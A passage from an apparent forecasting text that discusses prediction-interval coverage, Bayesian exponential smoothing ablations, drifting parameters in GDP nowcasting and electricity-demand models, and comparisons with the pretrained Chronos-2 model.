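Interpolating between the two levels suggests that a nominal 95 per cent interval would contain about 90 per cent of outcomes overall and about 84 per cent for yearly series. One-step intervals may do better because trend errors have had less time to grow. ARIMA intervals were slightly worse, covering 83.4 and 92.4 per cent.

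For yearly series, nearly twice as many outcomes fell above the intervals as below them. If the intervals' narrowness were the only problem, the two counts would be about equal, so the forecasts themselves were often too low. Widening the intervals equally on both sides is an inefficient way to correct this bias.

The usual explanations for the shortfall are parameter uncertainty, heavy tails, a changing error variance, and a model that is wrong from the start or becomes wrong later. Smyl and colleagues tested some of these by removing one feature at a time from their Bayesian model. The scores are interval scores (lower is better), divided by the average error of a naive forecast on the earlier data so that different series are comparable.

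| Version | Score, 90% interval | Score, 98% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian extension | 8.70 | 15.89 |
| With normal errors instead of Student t | 8.74 | 16.11 |
| With errors of constant size | 9.54 | 19.81 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 9.79 | 20.10 |

Heavy tails hardly mattered, but the model lost almost all its advantage at the 98 per cent level unless the size of the errors could grow with the level of the series. For a structural model, the nearest simple remedy is to take logarithms, which makes the errors proportional to the level, although in many series they grow more slowly than that. Choosing a power transformation automatically before exponential smoothing worsened the 98 per cent score from 20.10 to 23.86.

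Parameter uncertainty mattered for short series. Smyl and colleagues fitted the same exponential smoothing model with a linear trend by maximum likelihood and by Bayesian simulation. For yearly series (20 to 47 values), the Bayesian version cut the 98 per cent score from 84.8 to 48.9. For the "other" series (71 to 104 values), it raised the score from 15.8 to 20.0.

Even the full Bayesian model's intervals covered only 85.9 and 95.1 per cent of outcomes, barely more than those from ordinary exponential smoothing. The model scored better mainly because its intervals were wide where the errors were large. The shortfall in coverage probably comes from the choice of model and from changes after the forecast date, which no fitting method can correct.

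### Drifting growth rates

There is plenty of evidence that relationships change over time. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series*, for example, reports structural breaks that matter for forecasting in the vast majority of the series it examines. This evidence does not establish whether letting a parameter drift improves the forecasts.

In *Bells and Whistles of Nowcasting Models*, a Federal Reserve working paper from September 2026, García-Albán and González-Astudillo tested a drifting long-run growth rate for American GDP. They used a dynamic factor model, which summarises 25 economic series in a common factor and is more elaborate than a structural model of a single series. The drifting growth rate plays the same part as a varying slope. They combined it with three other optional features, which gave 16 versions of the model, or eight pairs that differed only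 in whether growth could drift. They compared the pairs on the 40 quarters from 2015 to 2024, at seven horizons.

Letting growth drift lowered the squared error by 13.3 per cent on average, or about 7 per cent in the units of GDP growth. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 40 quarters, including the pandemic. The gain was largest after the pandemic. The score for the whole forecast distribution did not improve, and scores for its lower tail worsened by 3 to 4 per cent. A forecaster who needs only a central figure may therefore gain from letting growth drift, but one mainly concerned with the risk of a recession may do better without it.

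Letting each series respond to the common factor with its own timing helped more, lowering the squared error by 16.8 per cent and improving the distribution score. García-Albán and González-Astudillo found that letting variances change over time improved the tails of the forecast distribution in some periods, especially before the pandemic, but did not consistently improve the central forecasts.

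### Drifting coefficients

Models with drifting coefficients have forecast electricity demand well, where there are many observations and the effects of temperature and habit change over time. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (Drobac, Brégère and colleagues, 2026) forecasts French demand two days ahead for every half-hour from January 2024 to June 2026, using models fitted to data from 2018 to 2023.

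Their standard model is a regression with nonlinear effects of temperature, past demand and the calendar. With coefficients fixed at their 2023 values, its root mean square error was 1,504 megawatts. Letting the effects drift with a Kalman filter cut the error by 15 per cent, to 1,280 megawatts. But the fixed version is a weak benchmark because nobody re-estimated it during the two-and-a-half-year test. In a structural model, the filter updates the estimate of even a constant coefficient with each new observation, so part of the improvement may come from updating the estimates rather than from assuming that the effects drift.

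Drobac and colleagues' own method, SigAdapt, is a linear regression on features that describe the recent paths of temperature and demand. A Kalman filter adjusts the weights of these features, and the final forecast averages several versions that look back over periods from 2 days to 24 weeks. The choice of features affected accuracy more than the changing weights did. SigAdapt's error was 1,168 megawatts, and it rose to 1,260 without the Kalman filter. When plain temperature and past demand replaced the features, the error rose to 1,625, worse than that of the standard model with fixed effects.

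### Comparisons with pretrained models

Drobac and colleagues included Chronos-2, a large neural network pretrained on a huge collection of other series, so a forecaster can apply it to a new series without fitting anything. They also included TiDE, a neural network that they trained on the French data.

| Method | Root mean square error (megawatts) | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| SigAdapt | 1,168 | 1.66 |
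| TiDE | 1,205 | 1.72 |
| Standard regression, drifting effects | 1,280 | 1.85 |
| Standard regression, fixed effects | 1,504 | 2.16 |
| Chronos-2 | 1,774 | 2.45 |

Chronos-2 was significantly less accurate than every other method in the table, while the difference between SigAdapt and TiDE could be due to chance. Chronos-2's largest errors came on public holidays and during cold spells. It also had less information than the other methods, because the only calendar inputs Drobac and colleagues gave it were the holiday indicators, so it had to infer the daily and weekly patterns. All the methods used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so every error in the table is smaller than it would be in practice.

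The results were closer on 31 public series of electricity demand and prices, where no method received holiday information. The methods forecast demand two days ahead and prices one day ahead. The table gives average root mean square errors on standardised data.

| Data | Series | SigAdapt | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, 2012 forecasting competition | 11 | 0.477 | 0.502 |
| Demand, 2014 forecasting competition | 1 | 0.235 | 0.254 |
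| Demand, 2017 forecasting competition | 8 | 0.310 | 0.332 |
| Demand, European countries | 6 | 0.417 | 0.403 |
| Electricity prices | 5 | 0.399 | 0.393 |

SigAdapt did best where temperature explained much of the variation in demand. It had the lowest error, or tied for it, on every series where including temperature in a simple calendar regression added more than 0.1 to the share of variance explained. Chronos-2 did better in the European countries, where few homes have electric heating, and in four of the five price markets. Prices spike suddenly, and a linear model on these features follows such spikes poorly.

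Some of the test data may have been in Chronos-2's training data. The competition series and much of the French data had been public for years before the model appeared in 2025. Any overlap would have helped Chronos-2, so it could explain some of SigAdapt's narrow losses but not its wins. The French results for the first half of 2026 don't have this problem because Chronos-2 was released before then.

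All the Kalman filter methods in these tests were regressions with strong predictors and years of hourly or half-hourly data. The results are good evidence for letting coefficients drift in that setting, but they don't show whether a local level model would beat a pretrained model on a series like the Norwegian road deaths, which has 34 yearly values and no regressors.
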